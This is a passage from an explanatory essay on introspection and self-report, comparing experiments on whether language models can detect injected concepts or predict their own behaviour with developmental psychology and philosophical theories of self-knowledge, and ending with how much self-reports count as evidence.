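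Most of the time the model missed the injection. In one case, when the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even a successful report could contain details that nobody can check, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey suspects these details are confabulated.

The wording of the question mattered too. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the concept. He tested no model newer than Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, so these rates may be out of date.

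Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. Johansson's participants relied on the photograph in their hand, whereas the model seems to have used a trace of its earlier state.

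### Detecting a thought or detecting something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that results like these do not show introspection in a strong sense. They think a convincing test should be impossible to pass using the input text alone, and should require the model to represent something about its own states, not just use them.

Singh and colleagues found that one well-known experiment fails the first condition. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and had it predict the group of new sentences. The model did better than chance. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial encoding of the words, and it did at least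 as well. The classifier was in effect an outside observer, and the model had no advantage over it. When Singh and colleagues used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Their objection concerns the second condition. In Lindsey's experiment, "somebody changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large would also pass the test, without any monitoring of thoughts. The same doubt arose about the toddlers who looked to a parent for help.

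To separate the two possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the text alone. Four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to tell them apart. The researchers could not test Lindsey's models, which are not accessible outside Anthropic.

This is a fair objection to the claim that models can recognise interference with their activations, but a weaker one to the idea that they notice something about their own state. If the text had put a model into an unusual state, the model's report was correct about the state and wrong about where it came from, like that of a 3-year-old who knows what is in the drawer but not how she found out.

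In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) examined how an injected concept leads to a report. They gave three models a text with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one token or at none. Each model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not have relied on its own output. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the tokens.

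| Model | Right label after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

An observer who could read only the text would have picked the right token 10% of the time. The models' scores are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues used the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

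They then looked for the parts of each model that produced these answers, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% or 4% of the total, influences whether the model reports an injection. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which token it names. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different token, the models tended to name that one, though less consistently in Gemma. When they reset the gate heads to their state without an injection, the models reported fewer injections, even if the router heads still carried the location.

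A model can therefore answer "none" even when it contains information about the injection. Siegler's second graders and the boy who paired off the checkers with his finger also had more information than they put into words.

The study also weakens the simplest version of Singh and colleagues' alternative. Random changes of the same size as the concepts did not let the models find the right token, so the models were not just reacting to large numbers. Zou and colleagues go further and argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its state as a state, and a path from an injection to an answer does not show whether it does. In either case, the models were reporting a disturbance that somebody else had caused, which does not show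 that they can describe how they add numbers.

### Comparing a model with another model

Researchers can train a second language model on the behaviour of the first, making it an unusually well-informed outside observer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to predict its own behaviour, such as the second character of its reply to a given text. They also trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model from OpenAI, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of text, Llama's predictions of its own replies were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's.

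The ability was narrow. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer. Even after training, they failed on questions about long replies, such as stories.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself, computing the reply it would give without writing it out and then reading off the second character. A child can similarly find out whether she knows what is in a box by trying to name it. Simulating itself gives the model an advantage over GPT-4o, which has to imitate a different system. But this only tells the model what it would reply, and it could do this perfectly without being able to say how it arrives at its replies.

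Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison. They reasoned that a model might predict itself better than a very different model could, simply because the two differ. So their 21 models included some that were very similar to each other, such as ones trained the same way from different random starting points.

They measured what a model had learned about grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences, one grammatical and one not:

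direct preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match its twin's, but they did not. The models scored well on both measures, so they had not misunderstood the question, but the two measures agreed only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

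"Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, though, so a model that knows grammar can answer it without consulting its own probabilities. The result is a good reason not to treat such answers as reports on a model's internals, but it is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues, who asked models about themselves and trained them to answer. Their experiment would be more convincing if the observer were the model's twin. Even then, it would be hard to interpret a result in which the twin predicted the model as well as the model predicted itself, because a twin that simulated itself would usually be right about the model too.

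### Models trained to have known preferences

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) created preferences in a model so that they would know the right answer when they asked the model about them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses the same method. The researchers train a model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine. Each character has random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The model never sees these weights, only which of two options the character would choose. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the character's weights are.

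Plunkett and colleagues found that models could accurately report how much weight they gave each factor in their choices, although their training had covered only the choices. The study resembles the one in which people chose between rental homes, except that nobody can work out these weights from common sense.

Atkinson and colleagues found that a model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose much as the characters would before it learned to report its weights accurately. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well but did not learn to report their weights accurately.

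The delay looks like the one in Siegler's experiment, and here the researchers could look for its cause. In the later version of the model, information about preferences appeared 5 or 6 layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this made it available to the parts of the model that turn knowledge into words. They tested the idea by training only the early layers of a smaller model that had failed to report accurately, and its reports became markedly better.

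They then looked for a structural sign of accurate reports that could be checked without reading the reports. They prepared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. For every model, they measured how much each trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that choosing and reporting relied on the same parts in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

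If this holds up elsewhere, it could help with reports that nobody can check directly. So far it separates groups of models in only one artificial task, and both averages are low. The reports are also barely self-reports, since the model describes what Gregor Samsa would want. It may be recalling a fact about him that it learned from many choices, rather than observing its decisions as it makes them.

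### Where the comparison with children breaks down

Many of the children in earlier experiments may have known more than they could put into words. That explanation is rarely plausible for a language model, which has learned from an enormous number of human explanations and can explain almost anything fluently. Weng's story about adding twos was muddled enough to show that something was wrong, but the model correctly described how to add 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, so only the tracing could reveal that it had used a different method. Children learn explanations from adults too, but a 5-year-old who describes a method clearly has probably used it or seen someone use it.

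Training can also change a model's reports about itself. Models that Lindsey tested before Anthropic had trained them to act as assistants often reported detecting thoughts when there were none, and none had more successes than false alarms. He also tested versions trained to avoid refusing requests. Some had many false alarms, but others did better than the released version of the same model, because some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such exercises. A denial may therefore reflect how a company trained the model to talk. Children may also hold back, but not because of such training.

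A developer could train a model to describe the two-route method whenever somebody asks how it added two numbers. Its explanation of 36 + 59 would then be correct, but it would give the same explanation if it had added them some other way.

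## Whether people observe their own thinking or infer it

A woman who says "I think the shop is shut" may be observing her own belief, or she may be inferring it much as a friend would. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about which people normally do. A good theory has to explain why 3-year-olds misreport what they believed ten seconds ago, why adults who know which stockings they prefer are wrong about the reason, and why people are often right about their own thinking.

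### One theory for every mind

The psychologist Alison Gopnik drew a bold conclusion from children's mistakes about their own earlier beliefs. Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, argued that people know their own beliefs and desires by applying a theory of how minds work. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many 3-year-olds are consistently wrong about what they believed a moment ago.
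2. They have similar trouble with other people's beliefs, and they improve on both at about 4, when they begin to understand that a belief represents the world and may represent it wrongly.
3. If children could observe their own beliefs but had to infer other people's, they should get the questions about themselves right much earlier.
4. So children apply the same ideas to themselves and to others, and adults do too.

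Adults find it hard to believe that they infer their own beliefs, because they seem to observe them directly. Gopnik compares this to expertise, which can make an inference feel like an observation. An experienced doctor, for instance, may glance at a rash and see measles, which she could not have done before her training.

A 3-year-old might instead observe her beliefs well but remember them poorly, though children of this age remember some of their other past mental states well. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich (2004) describe experiments in which Gopnik and Slaughter asked children to pretend that an empty glass held orange juice, and then hot chocolate. Nearly all the 3-year-olds could say what they had pretended first. Over 80% also remembered whether they had first imagined a blue dog or a red balloon. They remembered desires less well. Between 30% and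 40% of 3-year-olds who had been hungry before a snack said afterwards that they had not been.

On Gopnik's view, 3-year-olds can report past pretences because their theory of the mind already covers pretending, though it does not yet cover false beliefs. This is a good reply to the idea that they forget everything about their own minds. But in the Smarties task, unlike the pretending task, real pencils compete with the answer the child has to give. This probably accounts for some of their mistakes, since children do better when the tube is empty.

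Of the many commentaries printed with her article, Gopnik lists twelve that explained the false-belief results by some limit on how children process information. She replied that all twelve proposed different explanations, so any alternative to her theory was not an obvious one. This reply is weak because several limits could operate at once. Later work has also supported one of the proposed limits, since children do much better with a picture to remind them.

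Sobel's finding that children do slightly better on questions about themselves than on questions about other people at 3, and slightly worse at 5, is a problem for Gopnik's theory too. She could answer that children apply the same ideas to themselves and others but have different evidence, because a child has heard herself say "Smarties". But then the theory no longer predicts equal scores, and that prediction was the main reason to believe it.

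Meltzoff and Gopnik later added evidence from studies that train young children, and argued that children learn about minds by revising hypotheses, as scientists do. Such a study would bear on self-knowledge only if it trained children solely on other people's false beliefs and tested whether they also got better at recognizing their own.

### A mechanism that copies beliefs

Nichols and Stich object that Gopnik and her allies never made clear what evidence people use when they apply the theory to themselves. They consider three possibilities.

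Nichols and Stich call the view that people infer their thoughts only from their own behaviour the "crazy version". If it were true, nobody could sit still and say what they were thinking about, which people do all the time. If people also use inner evidence, proponents of the inference view need to say what that evidence is. Gopnik had suggested a vague sense of mental activity, "the Cartesian buzz", but a woman could hardly work out from a buzz that she wants to spend Christmas in Paris. If the evidence includes the beliefs and desires themselves, people can just read them off and don't need a theory to infer them.

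Nichols and Stich therefore propose a separate monitoring mechanism, which works by copying. Suppose a woman's mind stores the belief *p*, that the shop is shut. When the mechanism is active, it copies *p*, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and stores the result as a new belief:

*p* → I believe that *p*.

The mechanism copies desires and intentions in the same way, but puts a different phrase in front. Copying requires no understanding of minds, so Nichols and Stich think the mechanism is innate and starts working well before children can reason about beliefs.

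The mechanism that Nichols and Stich propose detects only a person's current mental states. People have to reason to work out what they believed earlier, what they will do next or why they acted as they did, and Nichols and Stich agree with Gopnik that this reasoning uses the same theory people apply to others. They can therefore accept most of what Nisbett and Wilson found. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson cited, participants took a placebo that they believed would cause palpitations and irregular breathing. They then tolerated stronger electric shocks than other participants did, presumably because they blamed the pill for how the shocks made them feel. Most of them denied that the pill had made any difference. They were wrong about what had caused their behaviour, but the result does not suggest that they were wrong about how they felt or what they believed.

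The same distinction explains why 3-year-olds know what is in a drawer but not how they found out. Saying how one came to know something requires reasoning, and children find this about as hard to do for themselves as for other people, as the distinction predicts.

The Smarties task is harder for Nichols and Stich to explain. A working monitor should have recorded "I believe there are Smarties in the tube" as soon as the child saw it. They suggest that it did, but that the child's immature theory then produced a competing answer, "I believed there were pencils", which the child gave because the memory was weak.

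They admit that this would look like an excuse without independent support, which they find in an experiment by German and Leslie. Each child hid a biscuit, then looked for it in the wrong place because it had moved while she was behind a screen. Some children watched a video of their own search, and others watched another child make the same mistake. Those who saw themselves were much more likely to say they had thought the biscuit was still where they had put it.

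If children had only a theory to go on, the video should have helped equally in both cases. But it may have reminded the child of hiding the biscuit rather than of what she believed. A child who recalls "I put it there" can easily work out "I thought it was there", so the experiment shows that her own memories help her, but not that any of them came from a monitor.

Nichols and Stich also point to tasks in which 3-year-olds report their own mental states better than other people's. In one, a child looks at a picture of a turtle that seems to stand on its feet from one side of the table and lie on its back from the other. After changing seats with the experimenter, 75% of 3-year-olds could say how the turtle had looked from their first seat. In another study, only 33% to 50% could say how it looked to the person opposite. The children who changed seats had already described their first view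 aloud, though, and may have remembered their words.

The comparison with pretending is even weaker. Rosen and colleagues showed children a television programme in which the characters sat on a bench and pretended to be on an aeroplane. Ninety per cent of the 3-year-olds said that the characters were thinking about sitting on a bench. Children do far better when they recall their own pretences, but the experimenters asked what the characters were "thinking about", a phrase that preschoolers use oddly even when they talk about themselves.

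Nichols and Stich conclude that their account is compatible with all the developmental evidence. They are right, but partly because the account predicts so little. It allows either the monitor or a theory of mind to produce an answer about oneself, and does not specify which will prevail when they conflict. It does predict that young children can detect their own current mental states, and Flavell's findings with preschoolers count against this. If the monitor was running while the children compared two crayons, they should have been able to report the comparison a few seconds later. Nichols and Stich could reply that nothing had activated the monitor, or that the children did not count comparing crayons as thinking.

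### What mistakes about causes and past beliefs leave open

Suppose a shopper says, "I think this pair is the best, because of the knit." She does think the pair is the best, but the stocking study gives reason to doubt that the knit is why. Similarly, a 3-year-old who says she thought the tube held pencils is wrong about her past belief, but she would be right to say she thinks so now.

One commentary on Gopnik's article argues that 3-year-olds may have direct access to the contents of their minds, but that they lack the idea that those contents represent something and can fail to match it. They would need that idea to answer questions about anyone's false beliefs, so questions about their own would be about as hard as questions about someone else's, even if they observed their own current thoughts perfectly.

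Errors about causes and past beliefs do not show that people cannot access their current thoughts. For example, people who failed to notice that the experimenter had swapped the photographs had lost track of an earlier choice, but they may still have been aware of their preference while they were looking at both faces.

Correct answers about current beliefs do not show that people observe those beliefs, either. The philosopher Robert Gordon pointed out that a person can answer "Do you believe there are pencils in the tube?" by considering whether there are pencils in the tube. If the answer is yes, she adds "I believe". She has thought only about the tube, not about her mind. Nichols and Stich do not think this routine can explain the basic facts of self-awareness. Desires are one difficulty, since considering whether there is ice cream in the freezer will not tell a person whether she wants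 some.

Bogdan, in *Why Self-Ascriptions Are Difficult and Develop Late*, argues that Gordon's routine also fails for past mistakes. It can produce "I believe there are pencils" but not "I falsely believed there were Smarties". He similarly objects that a monitor may let a child know that she has a belief and what it is, but not that the belief is about the world and might be wrong.

Bogdan goes further and claims that children understand other people's minds before their own. A child can see another person look at a box, which helps her understand that the person has a view of it, but she cannot see her own beliefs directed at things in this way. This gives a reason why 5-year-olds might do worse on questions about themselves, but it fits 3-year-olds badly, because they do slightly better on those questions.

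Detecting one's thoughts is also harder to separate from reasoning about them when a person has solved a problem in several steps. Nichols and Stich mention that people can work something out silently and then answer "how did you figure that out?", and they use this against the view that people know themselves only by their behaviour. Yet they classify explaining one's behaviour as reasoning, which needs a theory. The two claims are compatible if a monitor detects each intermediate thought as it occurs. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 could then report having had 315 in mind, but she would still need reasoning to say that 315 led her to the next step.

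### Interpreting one's own inner speech

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) rejects the monitor and gives a clear account of the evidence people use to understand their own minds, which Gopnik's theory lacked. He claims that people understand themselves through mindreading, the same ability they use to understand other people. Its only direct inputs are sensations and images, including the sound of inner speech. People can observe these, but they have to interpret them to find out what they believe, want or intend.

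If a man hears himself think "I should ring my mother", the words could express a decision, a wish or just guilt. According to Carruthers, the man uses his mindreading ability to interpret them as one of these, so quickly that he does not notice he is interpreting. He can tell which it is better than an observer can because he has words to interpret that nobody else can hear.

Carruthers (2011) also offers an explanation of why self-knowledge feels direct. He suggests that the mindreading system contains two shortcuts. If someone thinks that they are in a mental state, the system concludes that they are in it, and if they think that they are not, it concludes that they are not. When a friend says something surprising, we consider whether she is lying or joking, but we hardly ever do this with our own words, because the shortcuts rule out the possibility that we have misread ourselves.

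Carruthers's main argument starts from confabulation. People sometimes attribute thoughts to themselves that they almost certainly did not have, and they make the same kinds of mistake about others. Carruthers infers that they are interpreting themselves in these cases. A defender of direct access can accept this and say that people interpret themselves only some of the time. Carruthers replies that the defender must then give a principled account of when people observe their thoughts and when they interpret them, and that no existing account fits the evidence. Many of the mistakes concern ordinary thoughts that people should have been attending to.

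Carruthers's best example concerns a current opinion, so Nichols and Stich cannot dismiss it as a mistake about causes or the past. Students who strongly oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. The experimenters make some students feel they have little choice, while others sign a statement that they are writing freely. Afterwards, only those who felt free report a milder opinion, and some even support higher fees. The two groups typically write equally good essays, so the students have not simply persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

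Other experiments suggest that people who freely argue against their own view feel bad about it, and that stating a milder opinion makes them feel better. If the experimenters ask how important the issue is before asking for an opinion, the students instead say that it hardly matters, though they rated it as important weeks earlier, and then oppose the increase as strongly as ever.

Carruthers argues that if a student could observe her real opinion, she would realise that she was lying on the questionnaire and should feel worse. Because she feels better, he concludes that she is not observing her opinion, and that her mindreading system has treated the answer that felt right as her opinion.

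The other possibility is that the question changes the student's opinion, which she then reports correctly. Carruthers says that there is no plausible way for a question to do this, but it might happen if she has no fixed opinion of an exact strength and has to form one by weighing whatever comes to mind. A student who wants to feel better about her essay might give more weight to the benefits of higher fees, and her milder opinion would then be real. The experiments as Carruthers describes them do not rule this out, because on either account the student's answer shifts only when somebody asks.

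A philosopher who replied to Carruthers's summary of his theory raised a different problem. If I say "fees should not go up" to myself, it seems I can infer that I believe it only if I know that I usually believe what I say to myself. I could have checked that only if I had some other way of knowing my beliefs. Carruthers could answer that the mindreading system relies on this connection without checking it, much as people trust their eyes before they know any optics. That would explain how people form beliefs about themselves, but not what justifies those beliefs.

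The same reply points out that showing people to be fallible is not enough to refute direct access, since its defenders have long accepted that people can deceive themselves. They claim that people know their own thoughts better than they know other people's, and Carruthers grants that reports of one's own attitudes are generally reliable. The results on choosing rental homes fit both views. Participants described their priorities better than observers who had seen every choice, but participants could also remember their own inner speech and images.

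Carruthers's theory fits some of the evidence from children. The few 4-year-olds who turned pictures in their minds could say so, as they should if people have direct access to images. The second graders who used the shortcut without reporting it may have had no words or images to go on, and so interpreted what they had done from the plus and minus signs. Carruthers does not emphasize such points and holds that evidence from child development cannot decide between the theories. Gopnik, by contrast, reached a similar conclusion mainly from that evidence.

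Carruthers has more trouble explaining why some people who carry Hurlburt's beeper say they were thinking something definite when it went off, but not in words, pictures or any other sensory form. If these reports are accurate, people have direct access to thoughts that he says they can only interpret. He has to treat the reports as fast interpretations of the situation, and nobody can show that he is wrong without an independent measure of what the person was thinking.

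Clinical evidence might better show whether people have a separate monitor for their own thoughts, because such a monitor could fail in someone who still understood other people, or keep working in someone who did not. Researchers have looked for such cases in schizophrenia and autism. Nichols and Stich think this evidence favours a separate monitor, but Carruthers disagrees. In 1991 Baron-Cohen found that autistic people who failed a false-belief question about someone else also tended to fail one about themselves, which looks like evidence for a single ability. But the question about themselves concerned a past belief, and Nichols and Stich would expect people to need a theory of mind to answer it, so a useful test would ask about current thoughts instead.

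### Recoding a skill so that it can be described

None of these theories does much to explain why a child can use a method for some time before she can describe it. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who co-wrote one of the twelve commentaries that Gopnik answered, made this her main subject. In her 1992 book *Beyond Modularity*, she proposed that a child first learns a skill as a procedure that the child can only run from start to finish. In her account, the rest of the child's mind cannot use the knowledge contained in the procedure.

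Once a child has mastered a procedure, her mind recodes the knowledge in a simpler and more general form. Karmiloff-Smith called this representational redescription. After one recoding, the child can use the knowledge for other purposes but is still not aware of it. After further recoding she becomes aware of it, and eventually she can put it into words. The original procedure stays intact, and she can still use it.

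Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children aged 4 and 5 often succeeded by sliding each block about until it felt steady. Those aged 6 and 7 tried to balance every block at its middle, and when the weighted ones fell off, they said that these could not balance. By 8 or 9, children could balance both kinds again.

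Karmiloff-Smith proposed that the middle group of children had recoded their skill as the idea that things balance at their midpoint, and relied on this idea even where it failed. Piaget's older ball-throwers seem to have done something similar when they described where a ball ought to start.

Her theory that recoding follows success contradicts Claparède's law, which holds that people become aware of what they do when it goes wrong. It also suggests a way to resolve the conflict with Ericsson and Simon, who say that practice makes steps unreportable. Children may be unable to report the practised procedure itself but able to describe a recoded version of it. If so, even a correct description does not come from observing the procedure, and the description can be wrong when the recoded version leaves something out.

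Gesture-speech mismatches fit the theory well. The boy who paired off the checkers with his finger while explaining something else was using knowledge he could not yet state. Siegler's second graders fit the theory less well, because they could usually describe the shortcut after a few sums, which seems too soon to have mastered it. A defender could reply that they never got any faster at it, so there was nothing left to master. But a week later, most of them again used the shortcut before they reported it. If the theory were right, they should have been able to report it at once, since they had already put it into words, unless they had forgotten the words and kept the skill.

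Karmiloff-Smith described what recoding achieves in more detail than how it happens or how long it takes, so the theory fits almost any delay between doing something and describing it. It also fits either side of the argument about self-knowledge, because a child might observe the recoded version or infer it. The theory does explain how a description can start to control the skill it describes. The children who insisted on balancing every block at its middle are one example, and the 5- and 6-year-olds who changed their crawl to match their own mistaken account of it may be another.

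## How much a self-report should count as evidence

A teacher hears a pupil say "I counted up from 8" and has to decide whether to believe him. For this purpose it doesn't matter whether he observed his counting or inferred it. She needs to know how much more often pupils say this when they have counted than when they have not. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = probability of the report if the process occurred ÷ probability of the report if it did not.

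Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose the teacher thought it equally likely that the pupil had counted or remembered the answer, which is odds of 1 to 1. If pupils are three times as likely to say "I counted" when they have counted as when they have remembered, the odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If they say it equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, however sincere the pupil is. For example, a boy who believes that he always counts will say "I counted" even after sums he did from memory.

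The starting odds matter too. If the boy had answered in under a second, the teacher might have given only a 10% chance that he had counted. The same report, with a ratio of 3, would then raise the probability to 25%.

A statement can be right most of the time and still have no value as evidence. In the invented example of a hundred children adding 8 and 5, one observer said "counted" for every child and was right about 60 of them. Her likelihood ratio was 1, because she would have said "counted" whether or not the child had counted.

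Asking again may not help either. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which would raise a probability of 50% to 90%. But if the boy is only repeating his first answer, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 75%.

### The same words before and after a discovery

The second graders who discovered a shortcut for sums like 18 + 16 − 16 often said that they had added and subtracted, but the value of that claim as evidence changed during the study. Siegler found that children who got only sums the shortcut could solve used it without reporting it 80% of the time on the three sums just before they first reported it. At least four in five of their claims to have calculated on those sums were therefore false by the study's coding.

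If the children said "I added and subtracted" on every one of those sums, they said it whichever method they had used, so the report had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence that a child had used the shortcut. Someone who already knew that the children were using the shortcut on 80% of the sums would have learned nothing more from the report.

Nobody could have identified these three sums before the child's report on the next one, so a teacher in the room would have had to go by the child's speed.

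Over the whole experiment, only 9% of the sums were unreported shortcuts, so a child's claim to have calculated was stronger evidence at other times. For example, a hypothetical child does 100 sums. She calculates on 40 and always says so. She uses the shortcut on the other 60, reports it on 50 of them and claims to have calculated on the remaining 10. She is therefore six times as likely to claim she calculated when she did as when she used the shortcut, and her claim raises the probability that she calculated from 40% to 80%.

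This child's reports of using the shortcut are even better evidence, because she never reports using it when she has calculated. A single figure for her reliability would hide that difference.

Siegler regards what children aged about 5 and older report immediately after a problem as valid evidence of how they solved it. The false claims are compatible with this view, since most of the children's reports over the eight weeks fitted their solution times.

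### When a report should be accurate

A researcher who can't measure the likelihood ratio needs another way to judge which reports to trust. Ericsson and Simon compare using reports to weighing things. Just as weighing requires at least a basic theory of how a balance works, using reports requires a theory of how people produce them. Their theory is that people can accurately report what they were attending to if they do so during the task or just after it and nobody asks them for causes.

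They distinguish three levels of reporting by how much extra work the report takes. At the first level, the thought is already in words, such as "carry the 3", and the person just says it aloud. At the second, the person has to put something like an image into words, which takes time but should not change the image. At the third, the person has to do thinking that the task didn't need. For example, a driver who has to call out every hazard must keep checking whether what she sees counts as one, and a person who has to explain his motives may need to work them out.

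The theory also limits how much detail to expect in a self-report. Ericsson and Simon think short-term memory records steps lasting a second or two, so a person may remember multiplying 45 by 7 but not how they recognised the digits.

A specific self-report is stronger evidence than a yes-or-no answer because people are less likely to give one without having done what it describes. In ordinary problem-solving experiments, researchers ask for the solution rather than just a show of hands, because a person could hardly give it without having found it. Similarly, a child who hadn't looked for the corners of a jigsaw first would be unlikely to mention doing so, but might well say yes if asked.

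For the same reason, Ericsson and Simon favour questions about particular occasions. They cite a method in which interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to think of one time when they had felt severe vertigo or disorientation, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt "that brought on the experience". The first request is a good one by the theory's standards, but the second requires the pilot to identify a cause. A pilot can remember that he was in cloud just before he felt dizzy without knowing that the cloud made him dizzy.

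### Forgotten steps and added ones

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested how well such reports work in practice. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem:

- adding three three-digit numbers mentally
- rearranging five letters, such as GORRI, into a word
- finding the missing figure in a visual pattern
- choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, for example between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30 (the second is better, at about $2.32 against $2.21).

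Each student solved one kind of problem silently and another while thinking aloud. They worked silently on the remaining two kinds and described their thoughts immediately afterwards, with a reminder. For one kind, the reminder was a replay of their own eye movements over the problem. For the other, half of the students saw only their own answer and half saw only the original problem.

Students who saw only their answer made 25% fewer statements about addition problems than students who thought aloud, and 74% fewer about visual patterns. About 82% of the early steps were missing, compared with 30% of the final ones. The problems typically took between 14 and 36 seconds, so even an immediate report can come too late to include how a person began.

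Students who saw the original addition problem made an average of 13.3 statements, 32% more than the 10.1 made by students who thought aloud. (The article calls this a decrease, but its counts show an increase.) Russo and colleagues suspect that people who can see the numbers reconstruct what they must have done and report it as a memory.

This suspicion is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that the extra statements were false. They were compared only with what other students said while thinking aloud, and those students may have left out steps because it is hard to talk and add at the same time. The instructions also required everyone to add the columns from right to left, so a student who reconstructed the steps would often have been correct. The researchers recorded eye movements on every problem and could have compared them with the reports.

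Forgetting and reconstruction weaken reports in different ways. Suppose 20% of people who took a certain step mention it, and 2% of people who did not take it also mention it. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability that someone took the step from 50% to 91%. Not mentioning the step is only weak evidence against it, since most people who took it don't mention it either. Now suppose everyone can see the problem, and the figures rise to 90% and 60%. The reports are more complete, but a mention has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

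Thinking aloud avoids most of the forgetting, but it changed how well the students did. Those who thought aloud chose the better gamble 20 percentage points more often than students who worked silently, but their accuracy at addition was 14 points lower. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for the worse addition, because adding puts a heavy load on short-term memory, but not for the better choices between gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest that students took fewer mental shortcuts with the gambles because somebody was listening. If so, even an accurate report of how they chose while thinking aloud could be misleading about how they would have chosen in silence.

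Each of these comparisons is between groups of only six students, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. Russo and colleagues still consider thinking aloud uniquely informative, but they recommend including a silent group each time to check whether talking has changed the result.

### Interrupting people at random moments

Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, argues that his beeper method should produce more accurate reports than those either side of the debate had considered. He asks people only what they were experiencing when the beeper sounded. He does not ask why they had the experience, what in their surroundings produced it, or whether it was typical of them.

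Hurlburt points out that Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged their studies did not show that people could never report their mental processes accurately. They wrote that finding out would require procedures such as interrupting a process as it occurred, telling people to pay close attention to it and coaching them in how to report it, all of which Hurlburt does.

He objects that even Ericsson and Simon's best retrospective reports cover a whole problem, which may have taken minutes, while the reports he collects cover a moment that has just passed. He also doubts that thinking aloud can keep up with thought. People in his research often reported experiencing several things at once, such as an image and words, and some took as long as 30 minutes to describe one second of experience.

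Those 30 minutes are also a reason for caution. If short-term memory holds about four items, much of a half-hour description must come from elsewhere, and the person may be working some of it out during the interview. Hurlburt accepts that his argument doesn't guarantee that the method is accurate. The random timing gives people little chance to prepare a story, but nobody has an independent measure of the moment they describe.

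The method also leaves out questions about why people reasoned as they did, which caused most of the trouble. If a beep had sounded in the middle of Weng's sum, he might have reported thinking "4 and 4 is 8", but that report would not have explained why he chose to add. To check the reports, a researcher could sound the beep while people mentally rotate pictures, and see whether those whose response times rise with the angle of rotation are the ones who describe an image turning.

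### What a false report is evidence of

When people give a false report of how they reached an answer, they are often drawing on their own theory of how people think. The report may therefore be evidence of that theory, even if it reveals nothing about how they reached the answer. Ericsson and Simon treat reports as behaviour that a scientific theory has to explain, like response times, without assuming that the reports describe the process correctly.

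In the study of the job applicant who spilled her coffee, participants' reports of why they liked her did not match the actual effects, but closely matched the predictions of people who had never read her file. The reports were therefore useless as evidence of what had influenced the participants, though they were excellent evidence of what people believe makes somebody likeable.

The same applies to children. A second grader who uses the shortcut and says that she added and subtracted may believe that this is how anyone solves a sum with a plus and a minus. A preschooler who denies having thought about the shorter crayon may believe that people think only about the thing they choose. A teacher who knows this can correct the belief, which would be hard if she dismissed the report as wrong.

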